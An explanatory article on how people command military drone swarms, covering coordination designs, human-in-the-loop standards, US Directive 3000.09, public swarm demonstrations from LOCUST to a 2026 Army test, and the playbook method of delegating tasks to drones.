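# How people command drone swarms: playbooks, collective control and the human veto

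## What a drone swarm is and where a person fits in

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and that a person commands as a group. For example, an infantry officer might draw a box around a three-story building on a tablet and order forty small quadcopters to search it. Software handles the flying from there. It checks which drones have enough battery, sends some to watch the exits and others in through the windows, gives each a route that keeps it clear of its neighbors, and sends a spare when one hits a wall. The floor plan fills in on the tablet as the drones search. To restart the search from the top floor, the officer gives the whole group another order. The officer is the swarm commander, the person who gives a swarm its orders during a mission; "operator" is the general word for anyone controlling drones.

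The attraction of a swarm is that it needs fewer operators. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) expected battlefields with hundreds of uncrewed vehicles and thought it desirable for one operator to supervise several of them, on top of an already heavy workload.

A usable way to tell a swarm from a large number of drones is to check whether one drone would do anything differently because of what happened to another. In the building search, it would. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of the American terms, describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and software aboard each quadcopter could adjust its flight path after the radio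 signal dropped. The analysis doesn't mention drones coordinating among themselves. Light shows are further from being swarms, although they look more like them. In the usual kind, designers compute every flight path before takeoff, and each drone follows its own path by clock and satellite position. If one drops out, it leaves a dark spot in the picture.

### Supervisory control

The officer with the tablet exercises supervisory control, which means setting tasks and monitoring while automation does the moment-to-moment steering. Chen and colleagues divide the job into five roles, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans before the automation starts, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome. In the building search, the officer plans which building to search and how many drones to risk. The box on the tablet is the instruction.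 The officer might intervene by pulling the drones out of a stairwell that soldiers are about to enter.

Chen and colleagues point out that how much monitoring and intervening a mission needs depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. This dependence is probably stronger with forty drones, since nobody can watch forty camera feeds to catch the errors a careless order allows.

### Four ways to organize coordination

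What a supervisor can monitor also depends on where the coordinating happens. Engineers have four basic options, and real systems often mix them.

A central planner is one computer, on the ground or in an aircraft, that collects every drone's position and sensor data, makes a plan for all of them and sends each drone its part. Because it has all the information, it can in principle find the best division of labor, and it can show a commander the entire plan before any drone moves. But it needs a dependable link to every drone throughout the operation. If an enemy jams those links or destroys the planner, the drones have only their last instructions.

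A hierarchy cuts the long-distance traffic. Drones fly in groups, each with a lead drone that reports upward. With a hundred drones in groups of ten, the computer at the top exchanges messages with ten leads. Links inside a group can be short and weak. The commander gets summaries (one group has cleared the second floor, another is still on the stairs) and loses some detail at every level. The design also needs a rule for replacing a lead drone that crashes.

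Drones that work by consensus divide tasks among themselves, without a central planner. In the building search, each drone might broadcast its estimates of how long it would take to fly to each unsearched room. Neighboring drones compare times, the drone with the shortest time keeps the room, and the exchange repeats until no drone's list of rooms changes. The drones need no link to their commander during this process, which suits a basement or a valley where radio is jammed, but they do need good links to one another and time for several rounds of messages. If every drone exchanged messages with every other, *n* drones would make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for a hundred drones, so designers often restrict the exchange to neighbors. The commander has no plan to inspect until the drones have settled on one and a drone has relayed it.

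Emergent coordination can work without any messages. Each drone follows a few local rules about what it senses nearby, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbors or matching their heading, and the group flocks or spreads out even though no drone's instructions describe a flock. A commander can also use rules of this kind to steer the swarm as one body. Jamming the radio links has little effect on such a swarm, and it can keep working after losing some drones. However, emergent coordination also gives a person the least information. A display can show the drones' positions if they report them, but there is no plan anywhere in the system to show. Engineers have to simulate the swarm or fly it many times to learn in advance what it will do.

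There is therefore a trade-off between making a swarm resistant to jamming and letting its commander see what it is doing. A military that expects to lose its radio links has a reason to accept less visibility.

### The loop, and who has to act

Military writing describes a person's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. A human in the loop must select the targets or approve the engagement before the weapon can fire. A human on the loop can monitor the engagement and halt it. A human out of the loop has no further part once the weapon is active, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates with full autonomy. These labels describe individual functions better than whole machines, because a swarm can choose its routes with nobody in the loop and still need a person's approval to fire. They also depend on policy.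 The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can run a whole mission cycle on their own, as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on whether to engage, which is a human in the loop.

Engineers draw a similar line by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Under management by consent, the system carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, while under management by exception it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. These are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. If the operator is distracted or the link fails, a level 5 weapon holds its fire but a level 6 weapon attacks, so the length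 of the veto window matters a great deal. Consent has a weakness too, because people tend to approve what a machine proposes. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarize, participants diagnosed faults in a simulated system with an automated aid that was occasionally wrong, and about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. That task is some way from choosing targets, but a commander with an approval button would have to resist the same habit.

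### Two standards for enough control

None of these terms specifies how much control is enough, and there are two competing standards for that. "Meaningful human control," which is contested, means that people, not machines, should in substance decide on the use of lethal force. US policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Just Security finds both phrases ambiguous, and the US wording is deliberately vague. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

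The American phrase requires people to take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of Congress. It does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop, although its wording might suggest closer control at the moment of firing. Someone who assesses the operational environment and decides to deploy a weapon can meet the requirement even if the weapon then operates autonomously. US policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects a number of news reports that said it did.

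This is too little for anyone who thinks a person must control each attack, but putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that control either. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the person with the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She also questioned whether someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could recognize a wrong recommendation fast enough to prevent harm. Her concern applies to swarm commanders, because their role is designed for supervising several drones at once.

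### Directive 3000.09

The American phrase is the central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that this definition was kept from the 2012 version. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can monitor and halt.

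The term "specific groups" is hard to apply to swarms. The department's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the directive does not specify how narrowly an operator has to define a group. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or are choosing targets themselves. This distinction determines which category the swarm belongs to, and it matters to the legal dispute over who is responsible for a wrong strike.

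The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The interface must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Reporting status is fairly easy when a central planner controls the swarm, but when the drones follow local rules, the designers first have to work out what the group's status is.

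Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets requires a new review. This matters for swarms because an update to the coordination software can change the behavior of the whole group. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, to defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, or to protect deployed drones. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would apply to the quadcopters searching the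 building only if they carried weapons.

The January 2023 directive appears from public evidence to be still in force, but a revision is overdue. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On September 16, Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the rule for autonomous weapons. The law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

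It is uncertain how the update will affect the human-judgment clause. Trump's memorandum does not mention the clause, but it calls for systems that respect the chain of command and for "controllability," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked what would mitigate the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

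In *Defining Autonomy*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right for a centrally planned swarm, since no single drone in it selects targets.

### Where a person can act

People can shape what a swarm does at four points. Before launch, they set the area, the time limit and the kinds of target, and decide whether the software is fit to use. When giving an order, the commander chooses the task and its settings and may select the target or group of targets. While the swarm carries out the task, the commander can redirect it or call it back. When the swarm is about to attack, someone may be able to approve or veto the attack.

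A person making decisions before launch or when giving an order must predict how the swarm will behave. To intervene later, they need a working link, a display that shows what the swarm is about to do, and enough time to react. US policy allows a person to make the decisive judgment before launch, whereas control by consent and control by exception both involve a person at the moment of engagement. If jamming cuts the link, the commander can no longer recall the swarm or veto its actions, and can influence it only through the orders and limits the drones already carry.

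## What swarm demonstrations have shown, from Perdix and LOCUST to today

Since 2015 the US military has shown the public a series of drone swarms, and armies and companies in Europe and China have followed. Most of what outsiders know about these demonstrations comes from press releases by the organizations that ran them. These releases are good evidence for what an observer could see, such as how many drones flew or whether a bomb hit its target, but weaker evidence for how the drones coordinated. "Collective decision-making" might mean that the drones divided targets among themselves or only that they kept their distance from one another, and the releases often lack the detail to tell which.

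### LOCUST and the 50-drone flight

The Navy's LOCUST program (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology, where UAV means uncrewed aerial vehicle) came first. In its April 14 announcement, *LOCUST* (2015), the Office of Naval Research presented recent demonstrations as a step toward launching 30 drones in quick succession from a ship in 2016. In one demonstration, nine drones flew in formation.

According to Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* (2015), a person could steer the three-foot Coyote drones over a line-of-sight radio link, or the drones could follow a predetermined path. To make them a swarm, the Navy had the drones share information, so that a team might protect a ship or a base, or overwhelm an adversary.

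Military & Aerospace Electronics (2015) reported that officials promised a person would always monitor the mission and could take control, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. That is easier with nine drones than with the hundreds officials had in mind when they compared a swarm's cost with that of one crewed combat aircraft. An operator who takes over one Coyote by radio leaves the rest to their software, so a large swarm needs some way to stop or redirect the whole group at once.

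Four months later, on August 27, 2015, the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small winged drones at once at Camp Roberts, California, beating the 30 it had flown five weeks before. *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (Hunsaker, 2015) describes two sub-swarms of 25 that exchanged information over wireless links and performed basic leader-follower behaviors. In leader-follower flight, one aircraft flies a route and the others hold positions relative to it. This was a swarm because the followers react to another drone, but they decide little beyond how to keep their places.

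Accounts differ on how many people controlled the Naval Postgraduate School's 50-drone flight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Naval Postgraduate School Fly 50 UAS at the Same Time* reported two operators, while Leswing (2015), in *Watch a swarm of 50 military drones controlled by a single person*, reported one. Two operators would mean 25 drones per person, half the number in Leswing's headline. Neither figure includes the launch crew, and Hunsaker's report has a photograph of an officer monitoring the launcher.

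The school's goals also show how far the flight was from collective decisions. Leswing reported that its researchers hoped eventually to stage an air battle of 50 drones against 50, in which the aircraft would decide together how to fight "instead of an operator telling each aircraft what to do."

### Perdix

In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, about twice as many as the Naval Postgraduate School had flown. The Department of Defense (2017) announced the test on January 9, 2017, the day after the television program *60 Minutes* showed it. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed the original drone, and engineers at the university's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for the military in 2013.

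The most specific result, according to the Department of Defense, was that a design made entirely of commercial components proved reliable under the launch conditions. The fighters released the drones through their flare dispensers at 0.6 times the speed of sound and minus 10 degrees Celsius. Using commercial components matters for cost, and the department wanted to find companies that could build the drones in batches of up to 1,000.

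The release is much vaguer about the swarm's behavior. It lists collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing," which presumably means the group adjusts when a drone drops out. William Roper, who directed the Pentagon office that ran the test, said the drones were not following synchronized programs but shared "one distributed brain." The Camp Roberts flight had a leader and followers, but Roper said every Perdix communicates with every other, so the swarm has no leader and can adapt when drones join or leave.

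It is not clear from Roper's description whether all 5,253 pairs of drones exchanged messages directly or relayed them through neighbors. The release also does not include the number of drones that failed, an example of a decision the group reached, or the orders its operators gave. The count of 103 drones is reliable, but "distributed brain" is a program director's description of his own project.

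Roper stressed that humans would always be in the loop on the department's future battle networks, a stricter commitment than US policy required. The test could not show how this would work with 103 drones, because the Perdix drones were unarmed and so nobody had an engagement to approve.

### Gremlins and OFFSET

The Gremlins program, run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, aimed to have a C-130 transport aircraft catch jet drones called X-61s in flight so that crews could reuse them. On the first flight, in November 2019, the drone flew as planned but crashed when its main parachute failed to open. In October 2020 the team tried nine times to catch a drone and missed every time. A C-130 caught one in October 2021, during a series of flights in which two X-61s also held formation autonomously. The trials tested flying and recovery, and the drones did not divide up tasks or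 choose targets, so Gremlins adds little to what is known about commanding a swarm.

OFFSET, a DARPA program on swarms for infantry, was larger. It ran six field experiments between 2017 and 2021 (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021), and the last one used more than 300 air and ground vehicles. That total covers two contractors' fleets, not drones in the air at one moment, so it is not directly comparable with Perdix's 103.

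### Golden Horde

All of these drones could stay in the air long enough to give an operator at least some time to change an order. The Air Force's Golden Horde program applied the same ideas to bombs, which cannot circle or return. Engineers working for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) took the Small Diameter Bomb, an existing guided weapon, and added a radio, a processor with collaboration software, and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. AFRL said the purpose was to let weapons respond to changes on the battlefield "without real-time human intervention."

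People made their decisions before the flight. They approved a set of plays, which are named, prepared group behaviors with adjustable settings, and the bombs could choose only among those. A mission planner also loaded constraints that the Air Force called rules of engagement. That term normally means a military's orders on when and how force may be used, but these constraints were much narrower, covering things like which kind of target took priority.

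After release, the bombs were supposed to work through a short sequence:

1. They open radio links to one another.
2. They compare what their seekers detect with the loaded rules.
3. They agree on the most important targets and on which bomb will attack each one.
4. The collaboration software passes the new coordinates to each bomb's navigation system, which steers the bomb.

The first flight test, at the end of 2020, broke down at step four. An F-16 dropped two bombs, which linked up and detected a GPS jammer. According to the Air Force account quoted in The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun*, the bombs checked the rules, found that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and together identified the two targets that were. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the guidance commands never reached the navigation systems. Without the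 new coordinates, both bombs flew to a fail-safe location.

Scott called the demonstration a partial success in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*. Inside Defense reported that the program's principal investigator, Steven Stockbridge, was "very pleased" because the networked parts had performed well and the team understood why the bombs had missed.

His judgment is fair if the question is whether bombs can agree on targets, but the result is more troubling for anyone relying on loaded rules to control them. The software correctly applied the rules for choosing targets, yet the bombs landed somewhere the group had not chosen. A separate precaution, the fail-safe location, limited the damage. On a test range that can be an empty patch of desert, but in a war a planner would have to find a place where a bomb could fall harmlessly, possibly close to the targets,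 before knowing where the bombs would be when something went wrong.

The fault would also have been hard for a person to catch. A commander watching the messages between the bombs would have seen them select the right targets, and the problem would have shown only in their flight paths.

The second test, on February 19, 2021, used four bombs. The team had corrected the fault and checked the new software in simulations that included the real weapon hardware. AFRL reported that the bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, followed their rules, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. The bombs divided the targets after release, and no person approved the individual assignments.

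For the third test, on May 25, 2021, two F-16s dropped six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, four from one aircraft and two from the other. AFRL (2021) lists three objectives. The first was to extend the radio network to six bombs and a ground station. The second was to send the swarm a new high-priority target from the ground station while the bombs were falling. The third was to have two bombs hit a single location at coordinated times, while two others hit two separate targets, also at coordinated times. The timing software handled the new arrangement without changes. The test base's own report, Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*, confirms that the bombs guided to their targets and accepted the update.

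The update from the ground is the most important of these results for a commander, because it showed that a person outside the swarm could still influence it after release. The update gave the bombs a new target, but the test's stated objectives did not include calling off an attack. Stopping bombs is also harder than redirecting them, since a bomb without a target still has to come down somewhere.

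Golden Horde did not become a fielded weapon. The original plan included a flight of networked decoys, small air-launched vehicles that imitate aircraft to confuse air defenses, and then one combining decoys and bombs. AFRL canceled both. It said that instead of demonstrating the technology on weapons from the Air Force's inventory, it would build the Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs real weapons with virtual copies, to test and improve collaborative weapons faster. AFRL announced the cancellations together with the success of the second test, so the software fault in the first test does not explain them well. After the third flight, Stockbridge said that the knowledge gained would carry over to the Colosseum phase.

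The technical case for the change is good. The three flights used 12 bombs in total and covered only a handful of situations. Six bombs can be assigned to three targets in 729 ways (3⁶), even before the planner varies the rules, the order in which targets appear or which bombs lose their radio link. No air force can drop enough bombs to try them all. But a simulation tests only the faults its designers put into it, and the first flight failed because of a loading mistake on the ground.

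### One operator, many drones

More recent announcements often emphasize how few people a swarm needs. In January 2025, Sweden presented a surveillance swarm with command software by the defense company Saab. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off and send back footage from above snowy forests. A Saab spokesperson said a single operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone, and that the drones in a swarm can carry different sensors and payloads.

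The video shows that ten drones flew and relayed pictures, but testing how well one person can direct several swarms would require a trial in which something goes wrong in more than one of them. Small drones also leave a commander little time to reconsider. Gosselin-Malo puts their typical flight time at around 30 minutes, and part of that is spent flying out and back.

The French company Thales similarly intends its SwarmMaster system to let drones work together under one operator. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported in 2026 that flight trials had begun, but the start of trials doesn't show how well the system performs.

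Chinese claims go much further, to one soldier directing about 200 drones, which is eight times as many per person as at Camp Roberts if two operators ran that flight. The number alone is not very informative, because if the software does all the steering, one command can send up 200 drones as easily as 20, just as one technician can start a light show. Giving parts of the swarm different tasks and noticing when one part is doing the wrong thing would be a harder test for the soldier.

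### Live fire

Demonstrations with live weapons have involved far fewer drones than the largest unarmed flights. The drone software company Auterion tested its Nemyx swarm system in Germany in December 2025. Militarnyi's *Nemyx System Tested in Germany* reports that, according to the company, drones struck two tank models at the same moment. Nemyx is supposed to let drones from different manufacturers join one swarm after a software update. That helps an army with a mixed fleet, but it also means that an update can change which drones belong to the swarm.

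In another test, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three Auterion-powered drones that destroyed three separate targets. The drones carried explosively formed penetrators, charges that turn a metal plate into an armor-piercing slug. Defense and Munitions describes the test as the first time any company has demonstrated a true live-fire strike by one person with several small, expendable drones. Three drones are few enough for one person to consider each target separately, so the test is weak evidence that the same arrangement would work with thirty.

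The German armed forces have tested a swarm network with a clearer place for human approval. Spartanat describes loitering munitions, which are drones that carry warheads and circle an area until they receive a target over a data link and then a command to attack. If a person gives that command, this is management by consent. An enemy with a good jammer could then keep the munition circling until its battery runs out. More than ten companies took part, and the military's own command software connected their different drones and weapons.

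The US Army's latest test was larger, but the human role in it is less clear. On November 12, 2026, at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany, a drone dropped smoke on a target. A launcher on an uncrewed ground vehicle called R3NEGADE then sent up a group of drones that struck the target autonomously. Soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade made a separate strike with a drone they flew by video, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). The ground vehicle had driven out of a standard shipping container. The Army's idea is to place such containers in advance and activate them remotely, which would keep soldiers away from the launch site.

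*R3NEGADE* (Δημητράτος, 2026), an article for a Greek defense news site, reports that the 18 drones in the test made a coordinated strike on a predetermined target. If a person picked that target before launch and the drones could attack nothing else, they count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, even though they flew the whole attack by themselves. The word "autonomous" in accounts of the test may therefore describe the flying more than the targeting.

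It is also uncertain whether the 18 drones were a swarm. Łysoń (2026), in *Mieści się w kontenerze i wypuszcza rój dronów*, notes that the Army has not explained whether they cooperated during the attack or carried out tasks prepared in advance. Drones can reach a target together without coordinating if each follows a preset path, as in a light show. To show coordination, the Army could remove one drone mid-flight and report what the other 17 did. Łysoń also notes a lack of detail on how the drones cope with jamming and whether they can hit moving targets.

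The table lists the demonstrations with a known number of vehicles. "Unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Demonstration | Year | Vehicles | Type of order | Live weapons | Person approved each engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST | 2015 | 9 | Formation flight, with a person monitoring | No | No engagements |
| Naval Postgraduate School | 2015 | 50 | Guidance of two sub-swarms of 25 | No | No engagements |
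| Perdix | 2016 | 103 | Unclear | No | No engagements |
| Golden Horde, first test | 2020 | 2 | Rules and plays loaded before flight | Real bombs; warheads unclear | No |
| Golden Horde, second test | 2021 | 4 | Rules and plays loaded before flight | Real bombs; warheads unclear | No |
| Golden Horde, third test | 2021 | 6 | Loaded rules and plays, plus a new target sent from the ground | Real bombs; warheads unclear | No |
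| Gremlins, first midair catch | 2021 | 2 | Formation flight and recovery | No | No engagements |
| OFFSET, final experiment | 2021 | More than 300, air and ground | Plays | No | No live engagements |
| Saab | 2025 | 10 | Surveillance tasks from one operator | No | No engagements |
| Auterion, Camp Blanding | 2025 or 2026 | 3 | Strike on three targets by one operator | Yes | Unclear |
| US Army, Grafenwoehr | 2026 | 18 | Strike on a predetermined target | Yes | Unclear |

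## Calling plays from a playbook

A football quarterback calls a play by name instead of telling each teammate where to run. The team has already learned the play, so the players can work out the details themselves as the defense moves. Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation, has argued since at least 1999 that people should direct uncrewed aircraft in much the same way, as he recounts in *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014). He later developed the theory with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. Their playbook is the set of plays that the operator and the automation share.

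The playbook was meant to reduce the number of people needed to control drones. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote that each drone flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. The DARPA program behind their work wanted one person to control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft, which would have taken at least 20 people at the old ratio. Better joysticks would not have made this possible, because nobody can continuously steer several aircraft at once.

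### How a play is built

A play is a tree of tasks. Its name, such as "Ground Attack," is at the top, and the tasks below it divide into smaller tasks. In Miller and colleagues' example, a ground attack must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and it may also include suppressing enemy air defenses. If the operator adds that task, the software must use either artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack to carry it out.

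The tree also fixes the order of some tasks. Flying in has to begin with takeoff, and if the aircraft form a group, they do so before heading for the objective. The operator has to set the target, but the software may choose the route.

Designers have to decide how far down the tree an operator can give orders. In one system the operator might need to set a drone's speed, while in another the smallest order might be to move to a position, with the software working out speed and heading. This choice limits what the operator can override later. If the smallest order in a building search is "search this floor," the officer can't keep the drones out of one room.

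Two programs carry out the operator's choices. The first, a planner, checks whether the request is feasible and fills in whatever the operator left unspecified. The second makes small adjustments as events unfold and passes commands to the software that controls each vehicle.

A play therefore leaves a lot open, but it has limits. Miller illustrates them with the Hail Mary, a desperate long pass in American football. Any number of players can run downfield, along any paths, and the quarterback can throw to any of them. If he runs with the ball instead, the play is no longer a Hail Mary, even if he gains more ground. These limits make a play useful for command because the caller can rule out some behavior without knowing exactly what the team will do.

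### Five ways to delegate

Calling a play is one of several ways to delegate work. *Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) lists five and specifies what the subordinate, human or machine, must do in each. The examples in the table apply these methods to the building search.

| What the person provides | Example | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find everyone in the building | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
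| A full or partial plan | Search the top floor, then work down | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| A negative constraint | Stay out of the east stairwell | Avoid it if possible, or report that it can't |
| A positive constraint | Keep two drones at the back door | Do it if possible, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Finding people matters more than saving drones | Choose the options that score best under those priorities |

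The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. If the top floor is sealed off, drones given the plan report that they can't follow it, while drones given the goal can start in the basement or look for another way in. Because goals give the software more freedom, a careful commander would usually combine them with constraints. Miller intended the five methods to be combined.

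His definition of negative constraints is too loose for armed drones. It requires the software to avoid a forbidden state if it can and to report if it can't, but it doesn't specify what the drones do next. Drones on a search might wait for an answer or carry on, but an armed drone approaching a hospital would need a definite rule.

Priorities are the most abstract method. The commander assigns values to outcomes, and the software chooses the option whose expected outcomes have the highest total value. If finding a person adds 5 points and losing a drone subtracts 2, a route likely to find two people and lose three drones scores 4. A safer route likely to find one person and lose no drones scores 5, so the software takes it, which might surprise a commander who thought these numbers put people first. Priorities are useful when a commander can't foresee the situation, but this also makes it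 hard to check in advance what the software will choose.

Miller's early planning screen for uncrewed combat aircraft combined a plan with positive constraints. It offered three top-level plays, including "Airfield Denial." An operator who picked that play had to mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly on a map. When the operator pressed "Finish Plan," the planner would either complete the mission plan or report a problem, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range. In the quickest case, five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft.

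An operator with more time or less trust could open up the task of flying in and choose between formation and dispersed flight, limit the altitude or add waypoints. The main attraction of Miller's approach is that the effort of giving an order depends on how much the operator wants to control. The prototypes implemented only part of the theory. They handled plans and positive constraints, but goals and negative constraints still needed changes to the software. A separate system used priorities to share out radio capacity on a battlefield network.

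### One call, from the headset to the drones

DARPA's OFFSET program used the playbook approach with a large real swarm. One of the two main teams, led by Raytheon BBN, built a system called CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). Its designers included staff of SIFT, the company where Miller works. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one commander used CCAST at the final field experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

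The commander stands in a closed room, with no view of the drones, and wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the training town as a three-dimensional model on a table. To inspect the outside of a building, the commander points a hand controller at it and selects "Surveil" from a menu.

The order goes to the dispatcher, a central program that turns plays into instructions for individual vehicles. This play requires a certain number of drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The dispatcher searches for suitable drones based only on what they carry and how close they are to the building, regardless of model.

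Each drone then plans its own route. The planning software builds a branching set of possible paths through open space and keeps revising the route as the drone moves. The drones climb above the rooftops and trees, fly to the building and descend to scan its walls. CCAST mixes central planning with local decisions, so the dispatcher keeps the vehicles apart in some plays, while in others they exchange positions and do it themselves.

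At Fort Campbell the drones searched for printed square codes, which stood in for things like explosives, enemy fighters and civilians. When a camera reads a code, the code's meaning and location go back to the command system, and an icon appears on the model town. A ring around an enemy fighter's icon shows how far away the fighter can disable a vehicle. The commander can also point at a drone to see its battery level, payload, current play and planned route.

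If the play fails, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed." If a drone's battery runs low, another can automatically take over. When the job is done, the drones fly back to the launch area, while ground robots wait where they are for another order. The commander can end the play early from a list of active plays, or order any vehicle to stop or return.

These reports depend on a cellular radio network that needs a clear line of sight from its base station to each vehicle. Vehicles regularly dropped out of contact, and those inside buildings had no contact at all. During one period of network trouble, the display was at least half a minute behind. A commander said they kept giving orders although neither the headset nor the dispatcher had accurate positions for the vehicles.

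### Choosing the drones, or leaving it to the dispatcher

The CCAST commander can be more or less specific about which vehicles carry out a play. The commander can name individual vehicles by call sign, specify a label to include every vehicle that has it, or leave the selection entirely to the dispatcher, as in the Surveil call above.

Naming individual vehicles gives the most control but takes the most time. One commander called it "not only tedious, but error prone," because it meant checking vehicles one by one to find enough suitable ones. The dispatcher sometimes mixed real and simulated vehicles, and when commanders couldn't rely on its choice, they had no attention left for anything else. Automatic selection is therefore almost necessary in a swarm of this size, and a fault in it can use up most of the time that plays are supposed to save the commander.

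The menus let a commander build an order from scratch, start from a form the software has partly filled in, or run a play immediately with its default settings. The last option is the quickest but depends most on the defaults being right.

### Mission plans and signals

Surveying one building takes one call. The CCAST team planned surveys of a whole town in advance, writing mission plans that linked many plays together and testing them in simulation. Once the crew had laid out the vehicles and switched them on, the software matched the available ones to the roles in the plan.

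Each step of a plan contains one or more plays. A step can begin when the mission starts, when an earlier step finishes, or when the commander or the software sends a signal. In the headset, a signal looks like a red button with a raised cover. Signals let the commander hold back part of the plan until conditions are right.

The first phase was usually surveillance. The planners divided the town into regions to reduce the risk of drones colliding on the way out or back, and they gave each region its own signal. In one run on November 17, with a pool of 125 simulated vehicles, the commander sent vehicles to the west side at 1:00 p.m. and to the east side at 1:01, then signaled for more to go to the center within the same minute. A typical second phase used the surveillance results to find a high-value target, and a third phase secured it.

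By pressing a signal, a commander in effect consents to everything in that phase. In an armed swarm, a commander who released a "find and secure" phase might be approving attacks on targets that no drone had found yet, unless the plays in that phase paused for further approval. One CCAST commander found using the plans fairly light work but felt real anxiety at the start of a mission, because a single mistake with a signal could have serious consequences.

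### Where plays break

The same commander found "no real mechanism" for changing a mission plan's structure during a mission, even when the drones discovered a new threat. The commanders generally ran the plan as written and dealt with surprises by calling extra plays, which works as long as the playbook has a suitable one.

Commanders sometimes had to set waypoints by hand because the available plays couldn't position a robot precisely enough. To disable certain mock explosives and enemy fighters, a ground robot had to get within short radio range without being disabled first. The commanders placed some waypoints within two feet of where they expected the target to be, and had to allow for errors in the reported positions of both robot and target. They also had to allow for the route planner, which might discard waypoints that were too close together or send the robot on a detour around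 the whole site. With the Golden Horde bombs, nobody could have taken over the steering by hand if none of the plays had suited.

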